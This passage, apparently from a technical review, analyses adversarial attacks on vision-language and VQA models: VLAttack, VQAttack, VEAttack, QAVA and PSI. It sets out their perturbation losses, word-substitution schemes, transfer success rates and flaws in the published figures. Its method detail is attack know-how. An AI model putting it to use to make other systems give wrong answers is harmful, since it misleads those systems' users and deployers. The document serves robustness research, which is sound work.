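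| ViLT | 50.36% (SSP) | 65.20% | 17.24% | 35.13% | 78.05% |
| BLIP | 11.84% (SSP) | 25.04% | 21.04% | 14.24% | 48.78% |
| UniTAB | 41.80% (FDA) | 48.40% | 14.20% | 33.87% | 62.20% |
| OFA | 40.02% (FDA) | 54.05% | 10.22% | 51.16% | 78.82% |

The BSA column shows how much of the weakness comes from the checkpoint, because BSA computes the perturbation entirely on $F$ and never uses the target's answers. It still changed about half of the answers or more on three of the four models, but only a quarter on BLIP, so the inherited weakness varies a great deal from model to model.

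Yin and colleagues found an even larger difference when they fine-tuned two CLIP image encoders to recognise house numbers in the SVHN dataset. BSA succeeded on 84.98% of images with a convolutional encoder, but on only 15.74% with a vision transformer. DTA was also relatively weak on this dataset after full fine-tuning of DINO, another transformer. Even with a budget of 16/255, a perturbation may fail against the fine-tuned model.

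On a captioning version of OFA, BSA lowered the CIDEr score from 145.43 to 2.16, so the captions had almost nothing in common with the human ones. But the VQA version still gave its original answer to 46% of the attacked questions. The two versions have different weights, but much of this difference is probably due to the language prior, which lets a VQA model answer some questions without a usable image.

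Changing both inputs helps, but the table doesn't directly show how much of the gain comes from combining them. An attacker could run the image and text attacks separately and count a success if either worked. On OFA, that could reach at most 54.05 + 10.22 = 64.27%, and only if the two attacks never succeeded on the same sample. VLAttack reached 78.82%, so at least 14 points must come from samples where neither change worked alone. The same calculation gives at least 2.7 points on BLIP. On ViLT and UniTAB, VLAttack's rate is below the sum of the two separate rates, so the table can't show whether combining the changes added any successes. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, running them separately would give about 71% on ViLT and 56% on UniTAB, six or seven points below VLAttack.

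### Which parts of the method matter

Yin and colleagues removed parts of VLAttack to see what each contributed to attacks on OFA and UniTAB on VQAv2. Using both encoders in the loss generally worked better than using either one alone. Adding the text attack helped, and so did submitting the stored questions together with the perturbed image. The full method, which also keeps updating the image for each question, worked best.

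Attacks whose loss used only the vision encoder had a very low success rate against ViLT on visual reasoning, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs. This is probably because ViLT has almost no vision encoder, so there are few features to disturb.

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of image steps for ViLT on VQAv2. The success rate rose sharply between 10 and 20 steps and was highest at 40, with no further gain at 80. With the total fixed at 40, the best split was five steps for the image attack and 35 for the search. They chose 20 steps for the image attack because a shorter one leaves more of the successful examples with a changed question. The reported 78.05% is therefore somewhat below what the method could reach.

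Replacing PGD with either of two other optimisers made little difference to VLAttack's success rate. On ViLT, the rate was 78.77% with an optimiser that accumulates momentum and 78.07% with one that randomly transforms the image at each step. On UniTAB, the random transformations lowered BSA's success rate from 48.40% to 42.74%, but VLAttack's later stages made up most of the loss, so its rate fell only from 62.20% to 61.22%.

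### How people judged the answers

An attack can change an answer without making it wrong, so Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge ViLT's answers after the attack on 650 randomly chosen samples. Three workers judged each answer alongside the original image and question, and the majority decided. The researchers did the same for SSP. The lower half of the table is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that the 650 samples come from the 5,000 used for the success rates.

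| | VLAttack | SSP |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely wrong | 287 (44%) | 179 (28%) |
| Not sure | 56 (9%) | 58 (9%) |
| Definitely correct | 307 (47%) | 413 (64%) |
| Attack success rate on 5,000 samples | 78.05% | 50.36% |
| Changed answers to expect among 650 | 507 | 327 |
| Largest share of changed answers called definitely wrong | 57% | 55% |

Workers called more of the attacked answers definitely correct than definitely wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a 78% success rate. The two results are comparable only if they come from the same kind of sample, and Yin and colleagues don't say where the 650 came from. If they chose only successful attacks, 64% of the changed answers under SSP would be correct but only 47% under VLAttack, with no obvious reason for such a gap. If they sampled from the 5,000, people rejected nearly the same share of changed answers for both attacks, which seems more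 plausible. The 650 may also include questions ViLT had answered wrongly before the attack, in which case even 44% overstates the damage.

On the most likely reading, about 143 of the 650 answers didn't change. Even if workers accepted all of these, they must also have accepted at least 164 changed answers, about a third of the apparent successes. This can happen because the strict scoring rule counts a synonym or a more specific answer as a success, just as it does "orange" for the red bus. On that reading, VLAttack made ViLT give clearly wrong answers in about 44% of cases. This is still a serious failure for a model that had answered all of these questions correctly, and it is well above the 28% for SSP.

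The human study doesn't correct for changes in the meaning of the question, because the workers saw only the original wording. If the attack changed "colour" to "size" in the bus question and the model answered "large", workers would call this definitely wrong. The problem is limited for ViLT. BSA alone reached 65.20%, compared with 78.05% for VLAttack, so roughly five in six successes probably involved no change to the question. On BLIP, BSA accounts for only about half of VLAttack's successes, so a study of BLIP would need to show workers the altered question with the original image.

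Yin and colleagues' code page lists only the BLIP and CLIP versions as released, so anyone repeating the ViLT study would have to write the ViLT version themselves.

### What the queries contribute

BSA alone is a pure transfer attack, with one submission per question. The full VLAttack also uses the target's answers to decide whether to switch from attacking the image to attacking the question, which word substitutions to keep trying and when to stop. Liu and colleagues therefore classify it as a query-based attack and argue that the number of queries limits its practical use.

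Yin and colleagues don't report how many queries their attack needed. The calculation above suggests between a few and several dozen for most questions, depending on how many substitutions pass the threshold. BERT-Attack's usual ranking of the words by importance would add about one query per word. An attacker who sees only the answers, not the output scores, would have to skip the ranking and try the words in any order, which would take more queries. An ordinary public service makes this many queries feasible, but they would leave a trace, because the same user submits nearly identical images and questions many times in a row.

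BSA, which doesn't query the target, reached 65.20% on ViLT, 54.05% on OFA, 48.40% on UniTAB and 25.04% on BLIP. With *VQAttack*, Yin and colleagues later reached a higher figure on ViLT, 79.00%, also without queries and through ViLT's own checkpoint, but they used different samples and had the help of the correct answers.

The comparison with older methods is also uneven, because SSP and FDA get one attempt per sample, while VLAttack can query the model many times and succeeds if any attempt works. When a model is almost undecided between two answers, nearly any small change may change its answer, and dozens of attempts are likely to include one that does. Comparing BSA with the older image attacks is fairer, and BSA beat them by 7 to 15 points on VQAv2. The experiments lack a control that gives random noise and random word substitutions as many attempts as VLAttack, which would measure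 the effect of retrying.

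## VQAttack: attacking VQA models of a different design

VLAttack, by Yin, Ye and colleagues, depends on having the checkpoint from which the developer fine-tuned the target, and on being able to try altered inputs on the target and read its answers. An attacker may not have these advantages, and *VQAttack* (Yin and colleagues, March 2024) does not require them. The attacker picks a public pre-trained model as the source, uses it to compute one altered image and one altered question, and submits the pair once to a target whose structure and weights are unknown.

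Unlike VLAttack, VQAttack needs the correct answers. A real attacker could usually look at the picture and write one down, but in the experiments the attack had every answer that counted as correct.

Transfer is harder here because the two models' features don't correspond. A checkpoint and a model fine-tuned from it compute related features, but the 300th number in an ALBEF patch token and the 300th number in a ViLT patch token can measure unrelated things. A perturbation transfers only if both models depend on the same properties of the image. For example, if both recognise kitchens by their cupboards and worktops, a perturbation that disguises these could mislead both.

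### Two image updates in each iteration

The attack adds random noise to the image and then runs 20 iterations, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each iteration updates the image twice.

The first update uses a feature-level loss that is the same as VLAttack's block-wise loss, except that the multimodal sum also includes the vectors for the question's words.

The second update uses the correct answers. The source model has no answer head, so the attacker can't raise its error on the question directly. But the source has learned to restore hidden words during pre-training, and Yin and colleagues use this ability as a substitute for answering:

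1. ChatGPT turns the question and a correct answer into a statement. "What room is this?" and "kitchen" might become "This room is a kitchen."
2. The attack hides the answer, which leaves "This room is a [blank]."
3. The source model receives this sentence with the perturbed image and assigns a probability to every possible word for the blank.
4. The attack changes the image so that the correct word becomes less probable.

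The prompt requires ChatGPT to include the answer in its output and to output only the statement. The first requirement matters because the attack can't hide an answer that ChatGPT has paraphrased.

With $N$ correct answers, the attack minimises what Yin and colleagues call the masked answer anti-recovery loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j\in M_i}\log p\bigl(z_{i,j}\mid Z_{i\setminus M_i},\,x'\bigr).$$

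$Z_{i\setminus M_i}$ is the statement for answer $i$ with the answer hidden, $M_i$ is the set of hidden positions, and $z_{i,j}$ is the correct word piece at position $j$. Suppose the source model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.80 on the clean image, so the loss is log 0.80 = −0.22. If the perturbed image lowers that probability to 0.15 and raises the probability of "bedroom" to 0.60, the loss falls to −1.90. In one of the paper's examples, a VQA model calls a kitchen a bedroom after the attack.

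A target model of another design may have learned a similar connection between what kitchens look like and the word "kitchen". If so, an attack that breaks this connection in the source model is more likely to break it in the target than one that only moves the source's features in an arbitrary direction.

The formula has a flaw when several answers fit the same blank. Suppose some annotators wrote "bar" because the kitchen has a long counter. This invented example compares two perturbations:

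| | "kitchen" | "bar" | "bedroom" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.10 |
| Perturbation A | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.93 |
| Perturbation B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −6.91 |

Perturbation A makes the model more certain of a correct answer, yet has a slightly lower loss than perturbation B, which makes the model choose "bedroom". A's loss is low because the logarithm falls sharply as the probability of "bar" approaches zero, even though the model was unlikely to give that answer anyway. Minimising the logarithm of the total probability of all correct answers would favour B, since that value is −0.02 for A and −2.66 for B. The feature-level updates may prevent outcomes like A in practice, but Yin and colleagues don't test this.

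The loss also limits the choice of source model, which must be able to restore hidden words, as ViLT, ALBEF, TCL and VLMo can. BLIP learned to generate captions instead, so an attacker starting from BLIP would need a version of the loss based on caption probabilities. An LVLM can answer questions without a new head, so an attacker using one as the source could directly increase its error on the answer.

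### Changing the question every few iterations

Yin and colleagues update the question less often than the image, for two reasons. Frequent word changes make the image's gradients fluctuate, and a short question has few words worth changing. Let $W$ be the number of informative words, meaning those that remain after the removal of stop words such as "what" and "is". With $M=20$ iterations, the attack updates the question at iteration $m$ if

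$$m \bmod \left\lfloor\frac{M}{W+1}\right\rfloor = 0.$$

| Question | Informative words | Interval | Iterations that update the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What room is this? | 1 | ⌊20/2⌋ = 10 | 10, 20 |
| What colour is the bus? | 2 | ⌊20/3⌋ = 6 | 6, 12, 18 |
| What is the man in the red shirt holding? | 4 | ⌊20/5⌋ = 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 |

Without the "+1", a question with one informative word would change only at iteration 20, leaving no iterations to adapt the image to the new wording.

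In these iterations the attack begins by updating the image a third time, using a loss that adds the similarity of the text encoder's features to the feature-level loss. The text encoder doesn't process the image, so the added term doesn't affect the image's gradient, and the third update is just another feature-level step. The term can affect the choice of words, but only once the question has changed. Before that, the text encoder's features equal the clean ones, so their similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The first substitution therefore depends entirely on the multimodal encoder.

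To choose a substitute for each informative word, the attack adds the gradient of the loss to the word's vector and treats the result as the vector of an ideal substitute. It ranks BERT's suggestions for the word by the cosine similarity between their vectors and this ideal one, then uses the first suggestion that keeps the new question's similarity to the original above 0.95. The attack repeats this for one informative word after another, so the final question may differ from the original in several words, whereas VLAttack changes at most one.

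For example, suppose word vectors have two numbers, "room" is at (1.0, 0.2), and BERT suggests "place" at (0.7, 0.7) and "space" at (1.0, −0.3). If the gradient shifts "room" by (−0.1, 0.3), the ideal vector is (0.9, 0.5). Its similarity to "place" is 0.96 and its similarity to "space" is 0.70, so the attack tries "What place is this?" first.

The result depends on the size of the gradient. If the shift were a hundred times smaller, the ideal vector would be almost the same as the vector for "room". "Space" would then rank first, at 0.88 against 0.83 for "place", and the loss would have almost no influence on the choice. The published formula has no step size. Yin and colleagues write that they "unitize" the gradients, which may mean scaling them to a length of one, but the formula doesn't include this scaling.

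The paper is also unclear about the direction of the updates. The text describes minimising the losses, but the algorithm adds the gradient, or its sign, which would increase them. The code presumably subtracts instead, at least for the image updates.

A substitute can pass the threshold and still change the right answer. For example, if a substitution produces the question "What place is this?" for a picture of a restaurant kitchen, "restaurant" would be a reasonable answer. Other substitutions leave the right answer unchanged, as in the paper's opening example, where the only change to the question is from "What color is the fork?" to "What colour is the fork?"

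### Success rates across five models

Yin and colleagues used ViLT, ALBEF, TCL and two sizes of VLMo, each in turn as the source model. They report using 6,000 questions from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA that every target model answered correctly before the attack. The targets are comparable because they all start with the same score. However, this selects easy questions, so the attack might change more answers on a typical sample.

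The table gives success rates on VQAv2. On the diagonal, the target is the VQA model fine-tuned from the source checkpoint. The averages are calculated from the published figures and exclude the diagonal.

| Source | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMo-Base | VLMo-Large | Average on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.00% | 30.36% | 27.96% | 25.72% | 25.98% | 27.5% |
| ALBEF | 21.60% | 75.16% | 61.32% | 42.32% | 25.98% | 37.8% |
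| TCL | 21.80% | 58.42% | 76.46% | 47.48% | 30.46% | 39.5% |
| VLMo-Base | 18.70% | 48.06% | 43.62% | 75.04% | 30.82% | 35.3% |
| VLMo-Large | 13.08% | 37.48% | 32.96% | 33.78% | 61.60% | 29.3% |

Attacks through the target's own checkpoint succeeded on 61.60% to 79.00% of questions, and attacks between different models succeeded on 13.08% to 61.32%. On TextVQA, the ranges were 48.70% to 66.20% and 8.40% to 46.80%, respectively. Yin and colleagues also report average success rates for each source model across both datasets: 34.23% for TCL, 31.88% for ALBEF, 29.33% for VLMo-Base, 25.51% for VLMo-Large and 22.49% for ViLT.

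The two highest rates between different models, 61.32% and 58.42%, are between ALBEF and TCL. These models have the same structure but different pre-training tasks, according to the paper's appendix, so the rates don't measure transfer across designs. The two VLMo models also share a structure and differ in size. Without the four pairs that share a structure, the rates range from 13.08% to 48.06% and average 30.8%. These figures are a more realistic estimate for an attacker who doesn't know the target's design.

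In ALBEF's column, the success rate is 75.16% when the source is ALBEF's own checkpoint and 58.42% when it is TCL, which has the same structure but different weights. With sources of a different design, the rate is between 30.36% and 48.06%. On this target, different weights reduce the success rate by about 17 points, and a different design reduces it by another 10 to 28.

Studies of image-text retrieval also find that attacks transfer better between models of similar design. In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024), one attack on image retrieval had a 95.58% success rate against TCL without using TCL's weights. The researchers attribute such high rates between ALBEF and TCL to their common structure. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024)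 reports that attacks computed on ALBEF transfer better to TCL than to CLIP. Attacks computed on CLIP with a transformer image encoder likewise transfer better to CLIP with a convolutional one than to ALBEF or TCL.

Structure doesn't fully explain how well attacks transfer, though. VLMo-Base is more like ViLT than ALBEF, since VLMo-Base and ViLT both have almost no separate vision encoder, a twelve-layer multimodal encoder and an answer head on the class token. Yet perturbations from VLMo-Base succeeded on only 18.70% of questions with ViLT, compared with 48.06% with ALBEF. ViLT was the hardest target for every other source on VQAv2. It is also a poor source, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its structure and pre-training being very different from the others'. Patch size may also matter, because perturbations can depend on where the patch borders fall, and ViLT's patches are 32 pixels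 wide while ALBEF's are 16.

### Older attacks under the same conditions

This table averages the VQAv2 success rates of VQAttack and three older methods, again calculated from the published figures.

| Attack | Changes | Through the target's own checkpoint | Between different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Question | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 42.3% | 16.0% |
| SSP | Image | 50.2% | 19.9% |
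| VQAttack | Both | 73.5% | 33.9% |

VQAttack had the highest rate for all 25 combinations of source and target, on both datasets. The comparison is fairer than VLAttack's in one respect, because every method gets a single attempt on the target. The methods also make similar numbers of image updates. The older image attacks and Co-Attack make 40, one per step, while VQAttack makes 42 for "What room is this?" and 43 for the bus question. Yin and colleagues applied the same random image transformations to every method they compared.

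However, VQAttack has more information than the older image attacks, since it uses the correct answers and SSP doesn't. But BERT-Attack had an advantage that VQAttack lacked. It needs a model that answers questions, so Yin and colleagues ran it on the VQA model fine-tuned from the source and then tested the resulting questions on the target.

BERT-Attack's success rate falls by only about a quarter when the target model differs from the source model, while SSP's falls by more than half. As in the retrieval studies, word changes depend less on the source model, but they rarely change a VQA answer. Most of VQAttack's success therefore probably comes from changes to the image. The paper doesn't report how many successful attacks changed the question or include a human study like VLAttack's, so it is unknown how many word substitutions changed the correct answer to the question.

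Success rates from the VLAttack and VQAttack papers shouldn't be compared directly. With the same budget and ViLT's own checkpoint, SSP succeeded on 50.36% of questions in the VLAttack study and 61.36% in the VQAttack study. Co-Attack's rate rose from 35.13% to 50.12%. The VQAttack study's scoring rule makes it harder for an attack to count as successful, so it can't explain the increase. The samples and the random image transformations are more likely reasons. A gap of 11 to 15 points for the same method is large enough to reverse a ranking of VLAttack and VQAttack.

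### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Two rows of the VQAv2 results are almost identical. They give the success rates of seven attacks on VLMo-Large, with ViLT as the source model in one row and ALBEF in the other.

| Source | BERT-Attack | R&R | DR | FDA | SSP | Co-Attack | VQAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 5.02% | 2.18% | 5.58% | 5.72% | 13.08% | 10.64% | 25.98% |
| ALBEF | 5.02% | 2.18% | 5.58% | 5.72% | 21.56% | 10.64% | 25.98% |

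R&R is another text attack, and DR is another attack on image features. Six of the seven values in the two rows agree to two decimal places, although the attacks used different source models. The corresponding rows for TextVQA differ in every column. The copy that Yin and colleagues deposited with the US National Science Foundation is the same preprint version and contains the same rows. Agreement this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two rows is unreliable.

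The sample size doesn't match the percentages either. With 6,000 questions, each additional success raises the rate by 0.0167 points, and no possible result rounds to 30.36% or 48.06%. But every VQAv2 figure in the paper is a multiple of 0.02, as expected with 5,000 questions. On TextVQA, three of the figures for the older text attacks (7.82%, 2.54% and 5.96%) are impossible with 1,000 questions. These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between attacks. If the VQAv2 sample was 5,000, the margin of error for a rate near 30% is about 1.3 points.

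### Whether larger models are more robust

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, because attacks computed on VLMo-Large have a lower average success rate than attacks computed on VLMo-Base. VLMo-Large has 562 million parameters and 24 multimodal layers, while VLMo-Base has 175 million parameters and 12 multimodal layers.

This argument uses the wrong figures. When VLMo-Large is the source, the success rate measures how often its perturbations cause errors in the other models. That rate could be low because VLMo-Large is hard to disturb or because its features have less in common with those of the other models. The averages also cover different targets, since each VLMo model is a target for the other. On the three targets they share (ViLT, ALBEF and TCL), VLMo-Base averages 36.8% on VQAv2 and VLMo-Large 27.8%. VLMo-Large is clearly the weaker source, but this doesn't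 show that it is more robust when attacked.

A better test compares the two as targets of the same source. The duplicated rows rule out ViLT and ALBEF as sources on VQAv2, which leaves four comparisons:

| Dataset | Source | VLMo-Base as target | VLMo-Large as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | TCL | 47.48% | 30.46% |
| TextVQA | ViLT | 19.50% | 8.40% |
| TextVQA | ALBEF | 28.30% | 16.20% |
| TextVQA | TCL | 34.00% | 18.60% |

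VLMo-Large's rate of wrong answers was 11 to 17 points lower in each case. Attacks through its own checkpoint also succeeded less often, at 61.60% on VQAv2 and 48.70% on TextVQA, compared with 75.04% and 66.20% for VLMo-Base. The conclusion therefore holds for this pair of models, although the evidence is in a different part of the results.

Generalising from one pair of models is risky. Transferred attacks on VQAv2 succeeded 43.6% of the time on average against ALBEF and 18.8% against ViLT, even though ALBEF has 24 transformer layers before its answer decoder and ViLT has 12. A model that resists transferred perturbations may also still be vulnerable to attackers who have its weights, as the white-box attacks on the much larger OpenFlamingo showed.

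### What each part of the attack contributes

For the main ablation, Yin and colleagues used TCL as the source and VLMo-Base as the target, and added the parts of VQAttack one at a time. The simplest version used only the vision encoder's features. They report that adding the multimodal encoder's features significantly improved the success rate. The anti-recovery loss raised it again, and jointly updating the image and question brought it to the full method's 47.48% on VQAv2 and 34.00% on TextVQA.

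The gain from the anti-recovery loss may come partly from extra computation. With this loss, each iteration updates the image twice instead of once, and the paper doesn't mention giving the simpler versions more iterations to compensate. Replacing the anti-recovery update with a second feature-level update would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra computation.

Further tests used VLMo-Base as the source and ViLT and TCL as targets, according to the figure caption. The results were mostly similar, except that adding the anti-recovery loss slightly lowered the success rate against ViLT on TextVQA. Yin and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, since ViLT learned to restore hidden words from the start, whereas VLMo-Base first trained on images and text separately. If they are right, the loss helps most when the source and target learned to connect images and words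 in similar ways, which an attacker who knows nothing about the target can't check.

### Transfer attacks on newer models

In 2025, Liu and colleagues still described research on black-box attacks against vision-language pre-trained models as in its infancy, with only a few methods available. Their HQA-VLAttack assumes that the attacker can read the target model's predictions, which VQAttack does not need.

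More recent work attacks LVLMs rather than fused models. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, 2026) presents PSI, which aims to avoid overfitting to one fixed objective on the source model. PSI constructs the altered image through a denoising process guided by cues from the original, which makes the changes harder to see. The paper reports that PSI works on open models, adversarially trained models and commercial systems including GPT-5 and Grok-4, and that it transfers better than earlier methods. This suggests that keeping a system's weights and design secret doesn't fully protect it, even when the system is far larger than the models VQAttack targeted. The results can't be compared with VQAttack's because the targets differ.

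## Attacks on a shared vision encoder when the question is unknown

Many LVLMs use one of a few public vision encoders, most often a version of CLIP, but pair it with different language models. An attacker who perturbs an image using such an encoder can therefore affect several systems at once, without knowing which language model any of them uses.

VLAttack and VQAttack both prepare an image for one particular question, but the attacker usually doesn't control the question. If the question is unknown, the attack has to damage features that most questions depend on. It can target the output of the vision encoder, which doesn't depend on the question, or the output of the alignment module, which may depend on it.

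### Patch tokens instead of the class token

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, target the encoder's output. Their attack is grey-box, since it needs the encoder's weights and the image but no question, answer or language model. With $V(x)$ for the patch tokens that the encoder outputs, it uses PGD to solve

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\bigl(V(x'),V(x)\bigr).$$

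This resembles the loss in PRM, the attack by Hu and colleagues, but uses only the encoder's final output instead of every layer.

Older attacks on CLIP often targeted the class token, because CLIP classifies an image by that one vector. LLaVA passes only the patch tokens to its language model, not the class token. An attack on the class token therefore affects LLaVA's answers only to the extent that it also shifts the patch tokens.

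Mei and colleagues estimate the size of this side effect for a single attention layer. If attention is spread almost evenly over $n$ patches, each patch contributes only about $1/n$ of the class token. A change to the class token then corresponds to a change of roughly $3/n$ as much in each patch token. Combining $n$ changes of this size gives

$$\frac{\lVert\text{change in patch tokens}\rVert}{\lVert\text{change in class token}\rVert}\ \lesssim\ \frac{3}{\sqrt n}.$$

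CLIP ViT-L/14 has 256 patches, so the ratio is at most about 3/16, or 0.19. The 3 comes from assuming that one of the layer's matrices stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1. Mei and colleagues measured a factor of 1.23 in the last layer, which raises the limit to about 0.25. The assumption of even attention is more doubtful, since attention layers are designed to weight some patches more than others. The estimate is therefore only a reason to expect the class token to be a poor target.

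The experiments support it. The table gives the VQA scores of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, where it scores 74.5 without an attack.

| Target of the attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens | 42.9 | 38.4 |

Adding the class token to the loss weakens the attack, presumably because part of the budget then goes to a vector that the language model never receives.

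Mei and colleagues also conclude that cosine similarity is the best loss on every dataset and at every budget they tried, but their figures include an exception. On VQAv2 at 4/255, a loss based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the features as if they were probability distributions, lowered LLaVA's score to 33.2, while cosine similarity lowered it only to 38.4. At 2/255, cosine similarity was clearly better, lowering the score to 42.9, compared with 59.4 for the Kullback-Leibler loss.

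### What the lower bound guarantees

A change in the encoder's features matters only if it reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues prove that it does when the alignment module is a single matrix $W$:

$$\lVert V(x')W-V(x)W\rVert\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert V(x')-V(x)\rVert.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ scales the length of a vector. The reported value for LLaVA-1.5 is about 0.597, so a 10-unit shift in the encoder's features shifts the language model's inputs by at least about 5.97 units.

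The cosine loss ensures that the encoder passes on shifted features. If the cosine between the original and perturbed features falls to $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, the features have moved by at least $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times their original length, which is 98% of that length at $c=0.2$.

The proof holds only if $W$ outputs at least as many numbers as it receives. LLaVA's alignment module expands each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so a matrix of this shape can preserve every direction. The Q-Former in InstructBLIP outputs far fewer numbers than it receives. A linear module that did this would have to discard some directions, and a perturbation that moved the features only in those directions would not change its output.

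The proof also doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5. The original LLaVA's alignment module was a single matrix, but LLaVA-1.5 has two, with a nonlinear function between them that maps strongly negative values to almost zero. If a perturbation changes a value between the matrices from −6 to −9, the function maps both numbers to almost zero and the change practically disappears. A lower bound for one of the matrices therefore isn't a lower bound for the whole module. In practice, the changes do get through. Mei and colleagues measured the shift before and after the alignment module, and both shifts grew with the budget.

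A larger gap remains because the bound guarantees a change in the language model's inputs but not in its answer. The model can give the same answer for many different inputs. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA still correctly answers a question about a monitor's brand after the attack.

### VQA scores under VEAttack

Mei and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps against CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested the resulting images on three LVLMs. They measured attacked scores on 500 randomly chosen samples per dataset and clean scores on the full datasets. VT-Attack, an older encoder attack, ran for 1,000 steps. It disturbs individual tokens, the relations between them, and the overall meaning of the image.

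| Dataset and model | Clean | VEAttack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 | VT-Attack, 2/255 | VT-Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, OpenFlamingo-9B | 48.5 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.6 | 41.5 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 21.0 |
| TextVQA, OpenFlamingo-9B | 23.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
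| TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 24.9 | 10.0 |

VEAttack is the stronger attack at 2/255 throughout. At 4/255, VT-Attack does about 17 points more damage to both LLaVA models on VQAv2, although Mei and colleagues describe the other attacks as less effective than theirs. With 500 samples, the margin of error is roughly four points, so chance can't explain the difference.

VEAttack's abstract reports a 75.7% loss of performance on VQA. That figure is the average for TextVQA at 4/255, while the average for VQAv2 is 45.2%. The language prior probably explains much of the difference, since a model can guess from the question alone whether it is raining more easily than it can guess the name on a shop sign.

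Guessing may also explain why doubling the budget lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 score by only about four points, since a larger perturbation can't stop the model from guessing some answers correctly. The white-box attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, which pushes the model towards wrong answers, lowered the score to 0.0 at 4/255.

White-box attacks generalise poorly to other questions, however. Mei and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with APGD and the answer loss, and tested each set of images on both VQA datasets:

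| Attack | Score on VQAv2 | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Answer loss, VQAv2 questions | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Answer loss, OK-VQA questions | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 38.4 | 21.9 |

Attacking the answer loss does more damage than VEAttack when the questions match, but VEAttack does much more damage when they don't, and it uses one set of perturbations for both datasets. VEAttack is also faster. Mei and colleagues report that it took 6.7 hours on the whole TextVQA dataset, compared with 22.7 hours for APGD.

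### Attacking with random questions

*QAVA*, by Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the attacker also has the alignment module. In InstructBLIP this is the Q-Former, which takes the question as input, so the attacker must supply one. Zhang and colleagues draw questions at random from the VQAv2 validation set, without checking whether they relate to the picture. The photograph of the bus might be paired with "What breed is the dog?"

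With $Q$ for the Q-Former and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the random questions, the attack starts from random noise and maximises the average squared change in the Q-Former's output:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{32\cdot 768}\bigl\lVert Q\bigl(V(x'),t_j\bigr)-Q\bigl(V(x),t_j\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

The divisor is the size of the output, 32 vectors of 768 numbers. This loss needs neither correct answers nor the language model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the answer loss, which used the model's own answers as labels. InstructBLIP answers the question about the dog even when there is no dog.

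The table gives VQA scores for the version of InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model, at a budget of 8/255. "Other" questions have answers that are neither numbers nor yes or no.

| Loss | Questions used in the attack | Overall | Other | Number | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.00 | 66.98 | 69.68 | 94.29 |
| Answer | The 50 test questions | 42.41 | 17.56 | 50.59 | 71.13 |
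| Answer | 25 random | 54.53 | 33.65 | 54.26 | 80.79 |
| Alignment module | The 50 test questions | 44.41 | 21.12 | 43.96 | 73.75 |
| Alignment module | 1 random | 45.70 | 21.70 | 46.29 | 75.60 |
| Alignment module | 25 random | 44.07 | 20.15 | 46.60 | 73.32 |

Attacks that use the answer loss are about 12 points weaker when the attacker doesn't know the questions. Attacks that use the alignment loss are not measurably weaker, and one random question works almost as well for them as 25. Questions that another LVLM wrote specifically for each image brought little improvement, with a score of 43.26 for ten of them against 44.85 for ten random ones.

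Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work. The most likely explanation is that the Q-Former's output depends much more on the image than on the question, so a perturbation that disturbs it for one question disturbs it for nearly all. The answer loss is more specific, because an attack using it can change the model's answer about an imaginary dog by altering a few features that matter for dogs, which leaves the bus recognisable. Running VEAttack on the same images would show whether the attack needs questions at all.

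Yes/no scores stayed near 73 under the alignment loss, well above the 50 expected from random guessing. Some visual information probably survived, and one of the two answers may also have been more common. With a different optimiser, C&W, the alignment loss with ten random questions reduced the overall score to 10.62 and the yes/no score to 18.41 on a version of InstructBLIP that uses another language model, FlanT5-XL. An attacker who doesn't know the questions can't turn each answer into its opposite, so a yes/no score this far below 50 suggests that the model often stopped answering "yes" or "no". C&W penalises large changes to the image but doesn't cap the change to each colour value, so the result isn't comparable with those at 8/255.

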